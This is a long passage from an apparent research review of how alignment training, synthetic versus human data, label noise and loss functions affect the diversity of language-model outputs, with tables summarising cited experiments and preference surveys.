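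When two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, whatever the value of β. This is usual in mathematics, where every correct answer earns the same reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same result for a simplified training process. So the penalty can preserve variety among equally good answers but can't create it.

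Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse, partly because they define collapse differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that it does, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a large enough reward gap, relative to β, puts nearly all the probability on one strategy. Both results can be true. At odds of 22,000 to 1, answer B is still possible, but a user who asked a hundred times would almost certainly never see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising an average score, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

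The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which it usually doesn't. In the *AlpacaFarm* experiments, PPO's performance typically peaked very early, and the right β depended on when training stopped and on the scale of the rewards. If training stops early, the model may keep much more variety than the table implies. A model may also end up with less, because a real network can't represent every possible distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't reach the ideal spread over all correct answers. When β is small, such a model can get nearly full reward more easily by repeating a few correct answers.

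Developers can also change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold so that the optimal model would produce them with equal probability, and reported gains in both quality and diversity. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability out. One small model trained this way produced gibberish, with a perplexity above 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Limiting the spread to text that was plausible under the starting model avoided the problem, and brought two models 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did.

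### Noisy human labels and biased model labels

These formulas apply to both human and synthetic labels. By Lambert's rule of thumb, the main kind of error is noise in human labels and bias in synthetic ones.

Noise shrinks the margin by which labels favour the better answer. If annotators pick the wrong answer at random 30% of the time, 70% of labels favour a clearly better answer instead of 100%. Its lead over a coin toss falls from 50 percentage points to 20, or 0.4 of its original size. In general, a flip rate of η multiplies the lead by 1 − 2η.

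The ranking survives. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the error rate that a classifier will appear to have when the test labels are noisy:

apparent error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

When 30% of the labels are flipped, two reward models with true error rates of 10% and 20% appear to have error rates of 34% and 38%. The better model's error rate is still lower, but by 4 points instead of 10. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4², or about six, times as many labels. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) find the same factor of 0.4 for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate. For a fixed number of labels, their bound on the error is 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as large when 30% of the labels are flipped.

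Noisy preference labels leave more variety in the trained model. If 80% of people prefer A, flipping 30% of the labels at random reduces the share favoring A to 62%, by a formula in *ROPO* (2024). At a β of 0.1, the odds favoring A at the optimum then fall from about a million to one to 134 to one. The amount of variety therefore depends partly on the annotators' mistakes. A model that labels every such pair the same way reduces variety, because the fitted reward gap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

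Bias is error in the same direction each time, so collecting more labels doesn't remove it. The documentation for AlpacaEval's *alpaca eval* package gives estimates of bias and variance based on about 650 instructions with four human judgements each. In the table, bias is how often an annotator's most common choice differs from people's most common choice. Variance is how often a single choice differs from the same annotator's most common one.

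| Annotator | Bias | Variance | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0% (by definition) | 34.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4, as AlpacaEval's judge | 28.4% | 14.6% | 69.2% |
| A rule that picks the longer answer | 37.8% | 0% | 62.2% |

A single GPT-4 label predicted the human majority slightly better than a single person's label, because GPT-4's consistency outweighed its bias. With more labels, people predict it better. If human errors were independent, the majority of five people would be right about 78% of the time, while GPT-4's most common choice over four tries matched people's only 72% of the time. The package's developers think they overestimated the bias, because four judgements give an uncertain majority. The bias score of zero for humans also does not reflect any bias that people share. When two answers differed noticeably in length, people chose the longer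 one 64% of the time.

A consistent bias does not lower a model's score on a test whose judge shares that bias. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, but the labelling model always rates B higher. Training on its labels produces an assistant that always gives B, which satisfies only 40% of users. If the same model judges the benchmark, this assistant gets full marks, while an assistant that always gives A gets none. Human labels are therefore at a disadvantage on such a test even if they contain no mistakes.

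An experiment in *AlpacaFarm* is consistent with this. When people labelled the training data and judged the results, raising the reward improved the win rate up to a point, then lowered it. When GPT-4 did both, the researchers saw no decline. The decline returned when they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. They suspect that inconsistent labels make a reward model easier to exploit. However, the labeller and the judge changed together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of low noise from the effect of shared bias.

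The rule about noise and bias has exceptions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to flag doubtful labels. It flagged 48% in SHP, 39% in HH-RLHF and 6% in UltraFeedback. The lowest rate was 3.6%, in HelpSteer, which people labelled. If these were the true rates of flipped labels, HH-RLHF would need about 18 times as many labels as HelpSteer for the same precision. It is 17 times as large, and the two datasets did about equally well in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues. The match between 17 and 18 is probably luck, because cutting HH-RLHF by more than half barely changed its result. Software of this kind flags labels that don't fit the general pattern, so it can miss a consistent bias and flag an unusual taste as an error.

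Pan and colleagues point out that people disagree more on ambiguous prompts, so an average flip rate overstates the damage on easy pairs and understates it on hard ones. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in preference rather than error. When 40% of people prefer B, a model that allows only one right answer treats their labels as a 40% error rate. By the formula, it then needs 25 times as many labels to find the majority's choice, and it discards information about what the minority wants.

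A large number of labels can make up for a lot of noise in them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that replacing half of the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%, still far above chance.

People and models make different kinds of mistakes, so combining their labels should help, although simple pooling has had disappointing results. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) took 155,577 pairs that users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had labelled, and had Gemini 3 Flash label them too. They learned a weight for each training example from its effect on performance on a small, trusted dataset. A weighted mixture of human and synthetic labels beat both an unweighted mixture and either source alone. The experiments tested reward models, so they don't establish that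 assistants would improve as well.

### Model collapse over repeated generations

Model collapse is a separate process in which performance deteriorates as developers train each new model on the previous model's output. It can happen without any reward or preference for one answer over another. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to the career prompt suggest beekeeping. There is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 answers won't include beekeeping, and a successor trained only on that sample would have no example of the idea to learn from. Each later generation can lose more rare ideas in the same way. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists limited samples as one of three sources of error that build up. The other two are models that can't represent the full distribution and imperfect training.

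Most experiments comparing human and synthetic alignment data involve only one round, in which a generator writes answers or labels and another model trains on them. The concentration described above can happen within that round. Collapse also normally means worse performance. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error significantly higher than the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition, a model that outscores one trained on the same number of human examples hasn't collapsed, at least on that test, even if its answers are very uniform. Concentration and collapse can still reinforce each other, because a trained model's answers may end up in the training data for later models.

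The risk of collapse depends heavily on what developers do with the older data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that collapse is inevitable when each generation trains only on synthetic data, but that keeping enough real data in the mixture can prevent it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises research in which replacing old data with new synthetic data has very different results from adding the new data to the old. Even adding it is safe only under certain conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites more pessimistic findings that collapse can persist in mixtures of real and synthetic data and that accumulating data may only delay it.

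Lambert considers the strongest warnings out of date for today's leading models. He thinks developers should use synthetic data at scale, and that they can largely avoid collapse by mixing in human data, using several generators, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. That seems reasonable for pipelines that do all of this, but the filtering needs care. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a finding that biased selection can speed up collapse. For example, a quality filter that always scored lists above paragraphs would remove more of the 40% minority's preferred style with every generation.

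## Measurements of diversity in the data and in the trained models

Researchers mostly use four measures of diversity, none of which covers every kind. Three short answers to the career prompt, "find a mentor", "find a coach" and "take a course", show how each measure works.

Self-BLEU measures shared wording. BLEU, a score from research on machine translation, is the share of a text's words and short phrases that also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each answer in turn, treats all the others as its references and averages the results. One version does this for single words, for pairs of words and for runs of three, then averages the three figures and turns them into a diversity score:

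lexical diversity = 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU)

"Find a mentor" and "find a coach" each share two of their three words with another answer, and "take a course" shares one, so the average overlap for single words is 0.56. The average is 0.33 for word pairs, because only "find a" occurs twice, and 0 for three-word sequences, because none repeats. Self-BLEU is therefore 0.30 and lexical diversity is 70.

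Embedding distance measures how much texts differ in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. If the mentor and coach answers had a similarity of 0.9, and each had a similarity of 0.4 with the course answer, the average would be 0.57 and the distance 0.43. Unlike Self-BLEU, which counts "mentor" and "coach" as different words, embedding distance reflects that the two suggestions are nearly the same.

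Vocabulary growth is the rate at which new words appear as more text accumulates. The three answers contain three distinct words after the first answer, four after the second and six after the third. In large collections the curve roughly follows Heaps' law:

V(n) = K × n^b

Heaps' law models vocabulary growth as V(n) = Kn^b, where V(n) is the number of distinct words among the first n words of a text. Researchers fit K and b to the text. A smaller b means that the rate of new words falls faster as the text gets longer.

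The last measure is the number of distinct answers a model gives when it receives the same prompt repeatedly, with equivalent answers counted as one. The example has three distinct answers, or two if mentors and coaches count as the same. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses a specially trained classifier to decide which answers are equivalent. According to Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, its prompts are meant to elicit varied responses, and its diversity score runs from 1 to 10.

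Answer length affects all four measures. If "find a coach" became "find a coach or a mentor", every word of "find a mentor" would have a match, so "find a mentor" would look less original even though it hadn't changed. An embedding blends all the ideas in a long answer into one vector, which can hide a single unusual idea. Comparisons using Heaps' law take the same number of words from each collection, so they include fewer answers, and therefore fewer subjects, when the answers are long. Counting distinct answers also gets harder, since two lists of five ideas that differ in one idea could count as the same answer or as two.

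### Dolly's prompts with new answers

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) kept Dolly's prompts and had 12 models write new answers. The models came in three sizes, from about 8 billion parameters to more than 400 billion. Since the prompts were the same, any difference in variety must come from the answers.

| Measure | Human answers | Synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
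| Mean length (tokens) | 78.5 | 243.2 |
| Lexical diversity | 89.15 | 79.60 |
| Embedding distance | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| Exponent b in Heaps' law | 0.618 | 0.531 to 0.576 |

The human answers were more varied on every measure, but the lexical gap is less certain than it looks. The paper's main text describes the lexical score of 89.15 as overlap between different answers, while the appendix lists it as variety within individual answers. The appendix is probably right, because the trained models' later output scored 73 to 81 within answers and only 52 to 62 between them. If so, the score is weak evidence of whether one answer resembles the next. An answer three times as long also has more chances to repeat itself, and Schaffelder and Gatt did not correct for length.

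The gap in embedding distance, which they call modest, could hardly have been large, because they compared sentences from answers to thousands of different questions. A sentence about mortgages has little in common with one about volcanoes, whether a person or a model wrote them. The average similarity was 0.029 for the human sentences and 0.049 for the synthetic ones, about 70% higher.

After 10,000 tokens, the fitted vocabulary curves give about 3,700 distinct words for the human answers and 3,800 for those of Llama 3.1 405B. After a million tokens, they give 64,000 for the human answers and 43,000 for Llama's. However, a million tokens is about 12,700 human answers and only 4,200 of Llama's, so the human text covers three times as many prompts. Over the whole training set, the curves give about 81,000 distinct words for Llama's answers and 66,000 for the human ones, because Llama's answers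 contain three times as much text.

Schaffelder and Gatt then trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on different sets of answers. One Llama model wrote every answer in the single-source sets, while four models each wrote a quarter of the answers in the multi-source sets. The table gives the lexical diversity of the trained models' answers to new prompts, and the models' self-preference when judging summaries of 100 news articles. Self-preference is a model's average preference for Llama's summaries minus its average preference for the others, so zero means no bias. The last column compares all the models' summaries with human ones in the same way.

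| Model | Further training on | Diversity within answers | Diversity between answers | Self-preference | Preference for model-written summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Nothing | 75.1 | 55.1 | 0.258 | 0.558 |
| 8B | One small model's answers | 73.1 | 53.7 | 0.193 | 0.368 |
| 8B | Four small models' answers | 75.5 | 53.0 | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| 8B | Human answers | 76.6 | 52.1 | −0.013 | −0.013 |
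| 70B | Nothing | 78.1 | 58.4 | 0.238 | 0.620 |
| 70B | One medium model's answers | 75.8 | 55.1 | 0.179 | 0.613 |
| 70B | Four medium models' answers | 77.4 | 58.9 | 0.126 | 0.608 |
| 70B | One large model's answers | 77.5 | 57.2 | 0.149 | 0.613 |
| 70B | Four large models' answers | 78.8 | 61.7 | 0.122 | 0.613 |
| 70B | Human answers | 80.6 | 61.5 | 0.060 | 0.498 |

For the 70B model, as one would expect, single-source training reduced variety between answers, human answers increased it, and answers from four large models did as well as human ones. The 8B model's answers, however, were most alike after training on human data. The differences are small, and the comparison between answers used a sample of only 100. Embedding distance hardly changed for either model, and none of the differences in it were significant.

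The single source was always a Llama model, and in each size group Llama's answers to the Dolly prompts had the lowest lexical diversity. Some of the benefit of using four sources may therefore have come from using less text from the least diverse model. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number of sources from the effects of other differences between the sources. Adding generators may also increase variety less than expected, because Feuer and Hegde found that different companies' models write similar answers.

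Perplexity gave clearer results. The original 8B model had an average perplexity of 8.3 on human answers it had not seen. Training on single-source data raised this to 11.0, meaning the model became worse at predicting human writing. Training on multi-source data lowered it to 6.9, and training on human data lowered it to 4.3.

After training on human data, the 8B model chose every kind of summary, including the human ones, between 49% and 51% of the time. The training may have removed its self-preference, or the model may have been choosing at random. Its own writing also got worse. Llama 3.1 70B rated the quality of its replies to a set of harmful requests, ignoring safety, and the average fell from 4.95 out of 5 to 2.79. One reply was a list of 52 nearly identical items. The 8B models trained on synthetic answers stayed above 4.9. The judge belonged to the same family as the generators,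 and harmful requests are an unusual test of quality, but the training data with the most varied wording again led to the lowest judged score.

### Richer answers in a more uniform set

A model-written answer can contain more ideas than a human one even when the full set of model-written answers contains fewer different ideas. Suppose every model-written answer to the career prompt gives four of the same five ideas. Any two answers share at least three ideas, and a thousand answers contain only five in total. Ten people who each give one idea may give ten different ideas. A judge that reads one answer at a time sees four ideas in the model's answer and one in the person's.

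Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found this pattern in a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged 46 of the 199 participants as probable users of a language model because those participants had repeatedly pasted in text or admitted using one. When asked how drone operators should handle people's data, the 46 participants' answers had a median of four themes and 31 words, compared with one theme and 12 words for the other participants. Yet the flagged answers were more alike in wording (an average overlap of 0.125, against 0.099) and in meaning (a similarity of 0.535, against 0.347).

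Length may explain part of this, since longer answers have more room to overlap. It is a weaker explanation for another question, about whom participants would like to have dinner with, because those answers were usually only a few words long. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing and five who chose Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153.

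The two groups also differed in where they came from. By the rates Xu and Malkin report, 41 of the 46 were on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about two-fifths of participants had closely related internet addresses. If a few people answered several times, that could have made the flagged answers more alike than answers from independent users.

In *EPSVEC* (2026), Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B write film reviews and compared them with real ones from IMDb. Far fewer of the generated reviews had a distinct opening (the first three words), and new openings became rarer as the model wrote more. A language-model judge still gave the generated reviews higher quality scores, which the researchers attribute to polish. A classifier trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones was almost never wrong about the generated reviews, probably because real reviewers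 more often have mixed feelings.

The base version of the same model wrote more varied reviews but was harder to keep on task. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used both versions to imitate a private dataset without revealing any of its records. They measured realism with MAUVE, which compares the overall mix of generated texts with that of real ones on a scale up to 100. They then trained a classifier on the generated texts and tested it on real ones.

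| Texts imitated | MAUVE, chat generator | MAUVE, base generator | Classifier accuracy, chat generator | Classifier accuracy, base generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 8.4 | 72.3 | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Yelp business reviews | 12.8 | 62.9 | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Biology abstracts | 35.8 | 62.2 | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Reviews of research papers | 11.9 | 33.0 | 67.6% | 66.4% |

The base generator's texts were far more realistic in all four cases, but they made better training data in only one. MAUVE measures more than variety, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. But the classifier was scored against known answers, and training it on much more realistic texts didn't reliably raise its score. Similarly, Ashok and May's synthetic claims had fewer duplicates than the human ones, but models trained on them performed worse.

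*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) checked 200 examples from each of four synthetic instruction datasets for errors. The datasets included Self-Instruct and a cleaned version of Alpaca. Errors were more common in tasks with a definite answer than in open-ended ones. The paper also states that human-written datasets cover a wider range of tasks, but the audit did not measure this.

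They then trained Llama 2 on 10,000 examples from each of two human and two synthetic datasets. The scores below measure the similarity between the trained model's answers and reference answers.

| Training data | Class | Structured tasks (FLAN 2021) | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Human | 0.339 | 0.424 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | Human | 0.229 | 0.281 |
| Cleaned Alpaca | Synthetic | 0.304 | 0.638 |
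| Self-Instruct | Synthetic | 0.132 | 0.244 |

In the structured-task results that Das and colleagues report, Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, beat Super-Natural Instructions, a human one. This contradicts their statement that both human datasets did better than both synthetic ones on these tasks. As in the 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues, human data had its best result on structured tasks and synthetic data on open-ended requests.

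### Losses from training itself

A model's output can become less varied because its training examples lacked variety or because of how training works. For preference training, the usual reference is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023). According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2026), that paper found that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar kinds of prompt better than models trained with SFT, but produced less varied output.

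Janiak and colleagues extended that work to more training methods. They started from a LLaMA 7B model already trained with SFT and trained it further with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO requires only a label of good or bad for each answer, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. They had each model answer every prompt 16 times and measured the embedding distance between the answers. For factuality, the table gives the share of answers that Llama 3.1 70B judged at least as accurate as a reference answer.

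| Method | Distance, AlpacaFarm | Distance, AlpacaEval | Distance, harder instructions | Distance, Reddit summaries | Factuality, AlpacaFarm | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Factuality, harder instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.211 | 0.370 | 74.0% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| PPO | 0.264 | 0.302 | 0.209 | 0.340 | 77.6% | 58.9% | 75.4% |
| DPO | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.362 | 76.5% | 66.2% | 85.0% |
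| KTO | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.346 | 79.7% | 66.9% | 85.8% |
| ORPO | 0.260 | 0.308 | 0.212 | 0.375 | 77.6% | 62.1% | 81.1% |

In Janiak and colleagues' experiments, DPO and KTO reduced diversity, but PPO's answers were more varied than the SFT model's on two of the four test sets. The paper nonetheless concludes that every method except ORPO reduced diversity. PPO's answers may have stayed varied because of an unusually strong KL penalty. Janiak and colleagues set β to 0.4, whereas *AlpacaFarm* had used 0.02 with human labels, although the two values are only comparable if the rewards are on the same scale. When they averaged embedding distance with two other measures of diversity, the methods hardly differed.

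KTO had the largest single loss of diversity and the highest factuality on all three test sets. DPO also gained factuality and lost some diversity. ORPO improved slightly on both, so higher factuality doesn't always come with lower diversity. Synthetic labels are an unlikely cause of the losses, because training used 9,686 AlpacaFarm pairs, the same number as in the human-labelled version of that dataset. The rest of the preference data dealt with safety.

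SFT can reduce variety before any preference training begins. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained six general models on Alpaca and compared their answers before and after training, using story prompts and other short prompts. Self-BLEU rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, often doubling or tripling. The exception was Qwen3 8B on story prompts. This model had already had assistant training and tended to reason aloud instead of just telling the story.

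This experiment can't separate the effect of SFT from the effect of synthetic data, because a model wrote all of Alpaca's answers. The researchers repeated it with UltraFeedback, but models wrote those answers too.

### Changing the loss function

Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the decline in diversity to two effects of SFT. The model learns mainly the most common patterns in a small dataset and too little from the rare ones, and it forgets some of the alternatives it learned earlier. The two researchers combined two existing remedies into a new loss, TOFU (tempered focal).

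The first remedy, GEM, makes the training push on a word weaken sooner as the word's probability rises. Suppose the next word in the training answer is "mentor", and the model gives "mentor" a probability of 0.7 and "coach" 0.3. The ordinary SFT loss, −log p, pushes "mentor" up with a strength of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM is equivalent to using a sharpened version of the model's probabilities in the loss. Sharpening raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is between 0 and 1, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With τ at 0.5, this squares the probabilities, so "mentor" gets 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84 and the push falls to about 0.16. As a result, "coach" keeps more of its probability than it would under the ordinary loss.

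The second remedy, focal loss, comes from computer vision. It reduces the weight of tokens that the model already predicts well, so that rarer patterns count for more. For each token in the training answer, its effect is to multiply the ordinary push by:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

With γ at 2, a token that already has a probability of 0.9 gets only 3% of the ordinary push, and one with a probability of 0.3 gets nearly all of it. TOFU applies this weight to GEM's push:

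loss = −g(p) × τ × log p_τ

Here p_τ is the sharpened probability, and training treats g(p) as a fixed weight at each step. The table shows results for OLMo 2 13B, a base model, after training on Alpaca. Lower Self-BLEU means more variety, and a language-model judge scored quality out of 5. The last row gives results for another loss that aims to increase diversity.

| Training | Stories, Self-BLEU | Stories, quality | Short prompts, Self-BLEU | Short prompts, quality |
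|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

With TOFU, the stories were as varied as the base model's. Every row used the same training data, so Alpaca's uniform answers did not make the decline inevitable, and the ordinary loss probably caused much of it. But the new loss might also add variety, so the table doesn't show exactly how much of the decline the ordinary loss caused.

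The source of the answers also affects diversity. After ordinary SFT on the same prompts, Schaffelder and Gatt's 70B model had a between-answer diversity score of 61.5 when trained on human data and 55 to 57 when trained on one model's answers. The gap is modest, but their models had already been through assistant training and may have lost much of their variety before the experiment. They also compared answers to different prompts. Measuring how much of the lost diversity comes from the data and how much from the training would require training a base model on human and on synthetic answers to the same prompts, then asking each version the same question many times.

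### What it costs to restore diversity

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. When Janiak and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, the SFT model's embedding distance on AlpacaFarm rose from 0.069 to 0.258, a far larger change than any of their training methods made. Factuality changed by less than three points for every method, and in some cases it improved. But sampling at a temperature of 1.0 just follows the model's own probabilities, so it can't bring back an idea that training has made extremely unlikely.

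Using several generators also made little difference to the ratings of replies to harmful requests, where Schaffelder and Gatt's multi-source models scored within 0.02 points of their single-source ones.

TOFU's scores for judged quality were 0.1 to 0.3 points below those of ordinary SFT in all 12 comparisons, though still well above the base models' scores in nearly every case. On the knowledge tests MMLU and ARC, it did about as well as ordinary SFT. On NoveltyBench, it produced the most distinct answers in every model family, but the benchmark's usefulness scores varied too much to show a clear difference in quality.

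λ-PR is a warning about the measures themselves. It had by far the lowest Self-BLEU, but its quality was below the base model's. Strings of random words would have almost no phrases in common, so a diversity score means little without a quality score beside it.

In mathematics, the cost depends on how many attempts the benchmark allows. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained three mathematical models with each loss and tested them on MATH500, Minerva Math and GSM8K. They recorded the average share of correct attempts and the coverage, which is the share of problems with at least one correct solution among several attempts. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and test, their results are:

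| Loss | Correct attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 38.1% | 62.8% |
| GEM | 39.7% | 61.9% |
| TOFU | 35.6% | 66.5% |

TOFU raised coverage in all nine combinations and lowered the share of correct attempts in eight. On average, GEM lowered coverage and raised the share of correct attempts, so a training loss that makes stories more varied doesn't necessarily make a model try a wider range of solutions. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe TOFU's effect on correct attempts as flat or slightly negative, which fits most of the nine but not Qwen2.5-Math 7B on GSM8K. There, coverage rose from 81.7% to 88.0% while correct attempts fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. That model would lose about 13 points on a benchmark that averages single attempts and gain about 6 on one that counts the best of several.

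## Surveys of whether people agree on the best answer

Whether users lose anything when a model's answers become uniform depends on how much their preferences differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 models. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

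Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and for each chose one of four short answers, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with two at opposite ends of a scale and one in between.

Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, participation). A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's position on a scale was the average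 of their scores.

The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o scored every answer by comparing it with the balanced one. People's averages spread widely around the middle in all five countries. Almost all the models' English answers favoured both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. People differed much more within countries than between them, so giving each country its own model wouldn't solve the problem.

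The 41% figure excludes cases where people chose the default answer. They chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Picking at random would give 25%. Including those choices shifted people's scores towards self-expression, though many people in every country stayed on the survival side. In the United States, Italy and France, people chose the default answer more often than the other three combined, so an average score would favour it.

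Leaving out the default also left few choices per person. About 14 of an American's 20 prompts used these two scales, and 39% of those is between five and six choices, or roughly three per scale if the prompts divided evenly. If everyone had picked at random among the three remaining answers, averages of three choices would have had a standard deviation of 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores averaged many more answers, so they varied less by chance. The method therefore probably explains some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models, but it can't explain why the models all leaned towards the same corner.

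### Why labels on similar answers can't reveal disagreement

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a generator gives a religious reply 2% of the time and writes four candidates independently, about 8% of the sets will contain at least one religious reply (1 − 0.98⁴).

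In the other 92%, a religious labeller and a secular one both choose among four secular replies. They may both pick the warmest or the clearest, and their labels will match although they want different things. Now suppose a person's reward for a reply is its general quality, q, plus w × v, where v is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, and w is how much that person wants religion in the reply. The difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses is then:

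r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + w × [v(A) − v(B)]

When both replies are secular, the last term is zero whatever w is. Someone with a w of 2 and someone with a w of −2 are then equally likely to give any label, so even a million such labels would contain no information about w. DPO has the same limitation because its loss comes from the same formula. SFT on the preferred replies would only teach the model to write secular replies.

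Human labels therefore don't guarantee that a dataset captures human variety. When models write the candidate answers, as in HH-RLHF, raters can choose only among those answers, so their labels capture only preferences about how the answers differ. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this as a neglected source of bias in benchmarks too.

The problem is common. Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers independently from each model. On average, only 15% of these sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help.

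### Asking one model for contrasting answers

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely. A simple version prompts one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53%, although the prompt mentioned neither kind.

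To test whether this helps training, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate answers to prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset of 1,500 people's preferences. GPT-4o labelled the candidate that best expressed a chosen value. The researchers then trained Llama models on the labels, and GPT-4o judged whether the trained model expressed that value more than the original did. The table shows the win rate of the trained Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and DPO, where 50% means no change.

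| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Contrasting answers did best in 31 of 32 comparisons across four training or prompting methods and two model sizes. Using 21 generators helped much less.

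The experiment shows that contrasting candidates make a preference learnable, but not that people would like the resulting models better. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, and each set of labels followed a single value instead of the mixed wishes of real users. The win rates also don't measure general quality. One of the larger models began producing strings of numbers after DPO, and the researchers had to strengthen the KL penalty to prevent it.

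Zhang and colleagues then used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 preference comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Each conversation opens with three contrasting answers and a default one. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers, so people could still choose only among the values that this model produced on request. In India 69% of the annotators were men, and annotators in every country needed some English, but the researchers also provide smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

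### Repetition in open-ended answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied sameness without reference to particular values. They started with 37,426 short English prompts that people had sent to GPT-4. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them, about 70%, as open-ended, meaning they had many reasonable answers. Of these, 58% asked for creative writing and 15% for ideas. If the classification is roughly right, a large share of the prompts people send to chatbots have no single correct answer.

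The researchers had 25 models answer 100 of the open-ended prompts 50 times each. The average embedding similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

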